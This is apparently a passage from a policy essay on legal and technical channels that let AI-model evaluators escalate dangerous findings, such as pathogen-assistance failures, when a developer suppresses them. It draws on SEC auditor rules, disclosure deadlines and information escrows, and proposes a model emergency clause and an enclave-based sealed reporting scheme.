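If evaluators cannot disclose anything on their own judgement, the decision passes to whoever controls the release policy. The unilateralist's curse also applies in reverse when anyone in a group can block an action. Suppose five parties must all consent to a justified disclosure, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly refusing. The chance that the disclosure is blocked is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

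The real figure could be worse when one of the five is the developer, because Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone wants what is best for all and makes only random errors. A developer with a release in ten days has a financial reason to err towards blocking a warning. If it alone can veto warnings about its own model, the party with the most to lose decides whether anyone hears them.

Releasing a model is itself a unilateral act. If ten developers each had a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, there would be a 40% chance that at least one would release one. If the unilateralist's curse is a reason to silence evaluators, it is also a reason for outsiders to check developers. Armstrong makes the related point that large technology companies can distribute a harmful product so widely that governments struggle to regulate it afterwards.

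The possibility of disclosure can also improve behaviour before anyone discloses anything. A developer that knows a regulator might hear about a redaction has a reason to make only cuts it could defend. The evaluation organisation has a similar reason to keep a serious finding in its report, even when dropping it would protect its access. METR admitted that its relationships with companies affected how readily it contested redactions, so this pressure would be useful even in a conscientious organisation.

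Developers could respond by hiding more from evaluators. Critics of *Tarasoff* similarly expected patients to confide less in their therapists, though surveys never established whether they did. A developer has less reason to hide information if the evaluator can report only to a discreet authority.

Charnock and colleagues consider protection for individual evaluators particularly important when the agreement provides no outside route for escalation or the agreed route fails. They also expect outside escalation to be hard to establish while assessments remain voluntary. Individual protection is therefore most valuable when the developer is least likely to offer it.

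Better technology will not settle who should decide. In early 1963, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley explains that both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, rather than expert calculations. Similarly, an enclave can prove that a model gave dangerous answers to 4% of the questions, but people have to decide whether 4% is too many.

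### Could a machine do what a contract may not?

Many whistleblower laws void secrecy clauses that forbid protected disclosures. An enclave contains no such clause to void, but it can still silence people by keeping them from learning anything to disclose or from proving what they have learned.

A securities case shows how a technical measure can break a whistleblower rule. The SEC (2022) announced settled charges against David Hansen, a co-founder of the software company NS8. An employee had told Hansen and others that NS8 was overstating its number of paying customers. Hansen and the chief executive then removed the employee's access to company systems, including customer data. The charge rested on Rule 21F-17, which bans "any action to impede" contact with the SEC and isn't limited to confidentiality agreements (quoted in Whistleblowers Blog, *SEC Charges Tech Exec with Impeding Whistleblower*).

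SEC commissioner Hester Peirce dissented. Radical Compliance's *On Whistleblowers and Access to Data* quotes her argument that limits on access to a company's data "do not necessarily limit access to the Commission." The employee could still have called the SEC. Peirce (2022) also pointed out in a footnote that the SEC had itself proposed requiring investment firms to restrict access to their information systems. Hansen settled, so no court decided who was right.

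Peirce's argument would protect most enclaves. Companies have good reasons to restrict access to dangerous or valuable data, and an enclave that both sides set up before the test isn't a response to anyone's complaint. A developer that cut off an evaluator's access to the verdicts after the first fail would look much more like NS8. A developer might also look like NS8 if it insisted on unsigned verdicts and wrote in an internal email that this would stop evaluators from proving anything to a regulator. But the SEC's rule covers only possible securities violations, so it would not apply to most dangers from AI.

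The law could reasonably distinguish between keeping evidence from an evaluator and keeping the result from everyone outside the developer. Hiding the pathogen transcript protects the public, and an evaluator who knows only that the model failed can still tell an authority, which can ask to repeat the test. But a law that protects reporting won't help an evaluator who never learns the result, so legislators would also have to require that someone outside the developer receives it.

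## How could a lawful emergency channel be written into an agreement?

An evaluator's legal position would be much simpler if the developer agreed in advance to permit certain warnings. A disclosure the contract permits does not breach it, and the developer could hardly call it theft of a trade secret. None of the published evaluation terms include such permission, but researchers have outlined one for AI, and American financial auditors have worked under a compulsory version since 1996.

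Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of escalation for embedded assessments. Findings would go first to a senior employee who is formally accountable for the developer's response, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Because that person may have reasons to play down bad news, or too little authority to act on it, serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In exceptional cases, such as an imminent threat to safety, the evaluator would send a largely unredacted report to a government body. The developer and evaluator would agree beforehand which government body receives the report, how serious a concern must be to send it there, and what the evaluator must still leave out.

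The proposal also covers individuals. Agreements should contain exceptions to confidentiality that let an evaluator take a reasonably held concern to the relevant authorities, and should prohibit both the developer and the evaluator's own employer from retaliating. Prohibiting retaliation by the developer would fill a gap, because most whistleblower laws would restrain only the employer.

Charnock and colleagues leave the government level out of their recommended starting point and list it as a high-priority extension. They concede that the prospect of reports to government may make developers less willing to volunteer. They also don't examine which criteria should trigger escalation, which an evaluator with ten days left would need to know.

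An emergency channel can be useful even when the developer seems cooperative. During its pilot at Anthropic, METR found a bug that had left some AI agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. But METR's public report describes no procedure that would have applied if Anthropic had refused to fix the bug.

### What financial auditors have to do

Companies whose shares trade publicly in the United States must have their accounts audited. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act sets out what the accounting firm must do if it finds signs of an illegal act. The firm must first determine whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred. Unless the matter is clearly inconsequential, it must then inform management as soon as practicable and make sure the board's audit committee knows.

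The firm must report directly to the board if it concludes that the illegal act materially affects the accounts, that nobody has taken timely and appropriate action, and that this failure would justify a non-standard audit report or the firm's resignation. The company then has one business day to notify the SEC and send the firm a copy of the notice. If no copy arrives in that time, the firm must send the SEC its own report within one more business day, even if it chooses to resign.

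Much of this would suit AI evaluation. The company gets a chance to report itself, and the finding still gets reported if the auditor resigns. Private parties can't sue the audit firm over what it tells the SEC in these reports, and the SEC can fine a firm that wilfully fails to send one. An auditor can also truthfully tell an angry client that the law required the report.

The procedure covers only illegal acts, though, and releasing a model that helps with pathogens may not be illegal. Its one-day deadlines apply only at the end, by which time a firm and its client may have argued for weeks over what counts as "timely". A developer can also usually respond by no longer inviting evaluators, an option companies don't have with audits.

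Few cases reach the SEC this way. GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a review by Congress's audit agency, counted 29 reports between 1996 and May 2003. At that point the SEC was actively investigating ten of the companies, had brought actions against eight, and had closed the other 11 cases without formal action, sometimes because the company had fixed the problem. The rate has changed little since. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission*, from early 2025, gives an average of about five reports a year over 29 years.

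The accounting profession told GAO that the number is low because most companies act once an auditor raises a problem. The SEC similarly writes that the duty gives auditors more leverage over management. If so, the rule works mostly by getting companies to act before a report is needed. But some auditors plainly kept quiet. By May 2003 the SEC had brought seven actions against auditors for failing to report, almost as many as against companies named in the reports. It was also handling about 140 enforcement cases a year that involved accounting or auditing. These figures can't show whether companies' responses or auditors' silence better explains the low number, because many of those cases would not have met the conditions for a report and nobody counts the illegal acts that companies correct after a private warning.

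### When the auditor's own firm stays silent

Section 10A puts the duty on the accounting firm, so an individual auditor whose partners want to drop the matter needs another route, much like the employee in the pathogen case whose director won't escalate.

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties in large cases, but it normally excludes information that people learned as auditors or compliance staff. eCFR's *§ 240.21F-4 Other definitions* makes an exception if the person reasonably believes that disclosure is necessary to prevent substantial financial injury, or that the company is obstructing an investigation. The exception also applies once 120 days have passed since the person told a supervisor or certain senior officials.

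Another rule in the eCFR bars outside auditors of listed companies from receiving an award if their tip would be contrary to Section 10A. According to Accounting Today's *Auditors’ and accountants’ guide to SEC whistleblower awards*, the 120-day exception doesn't apply to them. But they can go to the SEC immediately if they have told a superior at their firm and the firm has not promptly reported the violation.

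These rules all concern awards. A whistleblower can be protected from retaliation without qualifying for one, according to FindLaw's *Whistleblower status, award eligibility, confidentiality, and retaliation protections*.

Awards to people in these jobs are rare. In December 2020 the SEC paid about $300,000 to a whistleblower. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Gives Rare Whistleblower Bounty to Tipster With Audit Duties* (2020) described this person as the fourth recipient with internal audit or compliance duties. The SEC had paid 124 people by then, so these four made up about 3% of recipients. That figure covers companies' own staff and does not show how often outside auditors come forward. The whole programme received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, according to the law firm Phillips & Cohen.

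The most useful part for AI evaluation is the auditor's right to act when the firm fails to. It gives the organisation the first chance to report, but a reluctant director can't prevent a report altogether. The 120-day wait would be too long for someone who has only ten days to act.

### Deadlines and sealed reports

Security researchers use deadlines to stop software companies from delaying a fix indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, or seven days if attackers are already exploiting it. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally allows 45 days. In 2025 Project Zero also began announcing the affected product and the deadline about a week after reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw.

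The deadline stops a company from keeping a flaw secret just by failing to answer. Publication also helps users, who can install a fix or stop using the product. No such fix exists for a pathogen, so when an evaluator's deadline expires, the finding should go to an authority and not to the public. The evaluator's deadline also has to fall before the release, however late the evaluator finds the problem.

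An information escrow deals with people's reluctance to be the first to speak. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) describes a trusted agent who holds a confidential report and forwards it only when agreed conditions are met. In its main example, a victim of sexual harassment deposits a complaint, and the agent passes it on only after receiving a set number of others about the same person. Victims don't know whether they are the first to file, so they have less reason to fear standing alone. Later complainants can't copy complaints they haven't seen, so matching details are better evidence.

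The drawback is that a true report may never find a match. Suppose three organisations test the same model, and each has an independent 50% chance of finding a danger and depositing a report. An escrow that needs two reports would release them 50% of the time. If each organisation instead had a 50% chance of reporting openly, an authority would hear from at least one of them 87.5% of the time. But if fear cut each one's chance of reporting to 10%, the authority would hear only 27% of the time, and the escrow would do better.

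Ayres and Unkovic would let people who have deposited a report in escrow still complain openly. They think escrows work best where people underreport real wrongdoing and more than one person is likely to know about it. Those conditions could hold if a developer repeatedly pressed different evaluators to drop findings. They fit the pathogen case poorly, because perhaps four people know and a matching report might arrive after the release.

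An escrow can also use a condition other than a match. Ayres and Unkovic cite a Denver addiction clinic where a patient could leave a self-incriminating letter in a safe, for the clinic to send if the patient used cocaine again. Similarly, the agent could hold an evaluator's sealed report and forward it if the developer missed a deadline or broke a promise to delay the release.

### Who could receive the report?

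In June 2024, researchers proposed creating a central coordinator in the US government to receive reports of dangerous AI abilities from developers and outside researchers and alert the agencies best able to respond. The proposal drew on reporting requirements in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

No single body does this job today. The American and British testing institutes can check a finding but cannot block a release, and the EU AI Office's reporting channel covers only breaches of the AI Act. California's Office of Emergency Services takes reports of critical safety incidents, which would not normally include a dangerous unreleased model.

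An agreement therefore has to name its own recipient. For a confidential finding about a pathogen, the recipient's technical skill and secure facilities probably matter more than its legal powers, since an authority that can't understand or protect the transcript would be of little use.

### A clause for the pathogen case

The following clause is written for an agreement with an American developer. Its steps follow the order in Section 10A, and "person" means anyone who works on the evaluation.

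1. A person may use this clause if they reasonably believe that a model could help someone kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and that the developer plans to release it without an adequate fix. The release need not break any law.
2. Reports go to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If it does not acknowledge a report within one day, the sender may also report to the UK AI Security Institute.
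3. A report may describe the model, the test, the finding, the release date and the developer's objections. Dangerous transcripts may travel only through the authority's secure system. Model weights, source code and unrelated trade secrets may not go at all.
4. The person first notifies the developer's head of safety, the safety committee of its board, and their own employer. They need nobody's permission. If they have good reason to expect the destruction of evidence, they may go straight to the authority, which then notifies the developer.
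5. The developer postpones any release until nine days after the notice, unless the authority ends the delay sooner. The committee has 48 hours to order a fix, which the evaluation organisation may test, or to refuse in writing. Silence counts as refusal. The developer then has 24 hours to notify the authority and send the person a copy. If no copy arrives, the evaluation organisation must report within another 24 hours. If it doesn't, the person may.
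6. The authority gives its opinion on the danger by the ninth day. If the developer releases the model against that opinion, it must say so publicly. An arbitrator, whom both organisations choose before the evaluation, decides whether anyone has broken this clause.
7. Neither organisation may sue, dismiss or exclude a person for an honest report, even a mistaken one. The developer may not end or reduce the evaluation organisation's access because of it. Each person can enforce this clause directly, it survives the end of the agreement, and it does not limit anyone's rights under whistleblower law.

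If the employee gave notice on the day the developer removed the finding, ten days before the release, the procedure would not delay the release.

| Time after notice | Latest point for |
|---|---|
| 48 hours | The board committee to order a fix or refuse |
| 72 hours | The developer to notify the authority |
| 96 hours | The evaluation organisation to report, if the developer has not |
| 9 days | The authority to give its opinion |

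The threshold of 50 people comes from California's SB 53, so large developers already have to plan for risks of that size. The person who sends a finding needs only a reasonable belief. If the developer argues that a textbook offers the same help, that could justify the authority rejecting the finding, but not anyone punishing the person who sent it.

An employee's right to enforce the clause directly is important because the agreement is between two organisations. Without that right, an employee might have to ask their employer to sue the developer on their behalf. The evaluation organisation also has to write the same exception into its staff contracts, or its confidentiality rules could forbid disclosures the agreement allows.

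A developer might accept the authority's opinion more readily as advice than as a veto. A stronger clause would forbid the release until the authority approved a fix, but that would give a testing institute a power that Congress has not given it. Neither version can authorise crimes, such as revealing classified information.

### Sending it through an enclave

A secure enclave could send the report to the authority without letting either side read it. Before the test, both sides would approve a program with two outputs, the ordinary verdict and a sealed message. The enclave would encrypt the message with the authority's public key, so that only the authority, which holds the matching private key, could open it.

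The message could include the model's dangerous answers even if the employee had seen only the word "fail". The authority would then have evidence that the employee never saw and so could not leak. It could also use the attestation to check which model and test produced that evidence.

If the enclave sent a message only when something was wrong, sending one would reveal the alarm. It should therefore send a message of the same length after every test, usually with nothing to report. A limit of about 1,000 tokens would leave room for a short account and an excerpt. Even a message that short could hide an encryption key, so the developer would need to inspect the code that writes it.

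An employee worried about something the test didn't cover could type a note into the enclave, which would seal it. The sealed note should be sent out immediately, because the side that runs the enclave can switch it off. An escrow agent, unable to read the encrypted note, could hold it and forward it when the 96 hours expired. If the developer ended the evaluation on the second day, the agent would still have the note.

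### Four ways it could fail

The authority might side with the developer. A testing institute that depends on voluntary access has some of the same reasons as METR to be tactful, and its government may want the model released quickly. The clause helps if the institute doesn't answer, but not if it acknowledges the report and then ignores it. Sending every report to two authorities would be safer, but would make a leak more likely. If each independently had a 20% chance of ignoring a report and a 10% chance of leaking it, using both would cut the chance that both ignored it to 4%, and raise the chance of a leak to 19%. The protection would be much weaker if both institutes were under pressure from the same government.

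The clause works worst between rival states. Neither an American nor a Chinese developer would let the other country's agency read its sealed reports. If each side's reports went only to its own government, that government could hide a violation it had ordered. A treaty could instead have the enclave send the details to the home authority and only "alarm" or "no alarm" to the other side. An alarm would entitle the other side to a second test in an enclave. This would reveal very little, but a government that controlled the first test could prevent the alarm, and an evaluator who typed in a warning might still face prosecution at home. A contract can't prevent that prosecution, so the treaty would have to bind both governments to protect evaluators, and evaluators would have to believe that the governments would comply.

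False alarms would be common, but the average delay would be short. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 models, the test raised 49 false alarms and 18 correct ones. If every false alarm delayed a release by the full nine days, the total delay would be 441 days, or less than half a day for each of the 980 safe models. The developers of the wrongly flagged models would still lose more than a week each, which could matter a great deal if they were racing a competitor. A second, different test during the first 48 hours would remove most of these delays. The agreement should also allow only one delay per finding, so that nobody can block a release indefinitely by resubmitting the same evidence.

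A developer could also try to stall until the release. Under this clause it would gain nothing by ignoring the notice or bringing the release forward, because silence counts as refusal and the delay begins with the notice. It could make a small change and call the result a new model, so the delay should cover any version that the developer has not shown to be free of the problem. It could also break its promise and release the model on the third day. The arbitrator might later award damages, but a large developer could accept them as a business expense, and by then anyone could be using the model.

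The agreement could discourage a breach by letting the escrow agent publish one sentence if it happened: "The developer released this model while an emergency safety report was unresolved." The sentence might point an attacker to the model, but it would also embarrass the developer when it most wanted good publicity. A developer that foresaw this might refuse to sign, and nobody could force it to while testing remains voluntary. Legislators could change that by requiring an emergency clause in compulsory audits, such as those that begin in Illinois in 2028.
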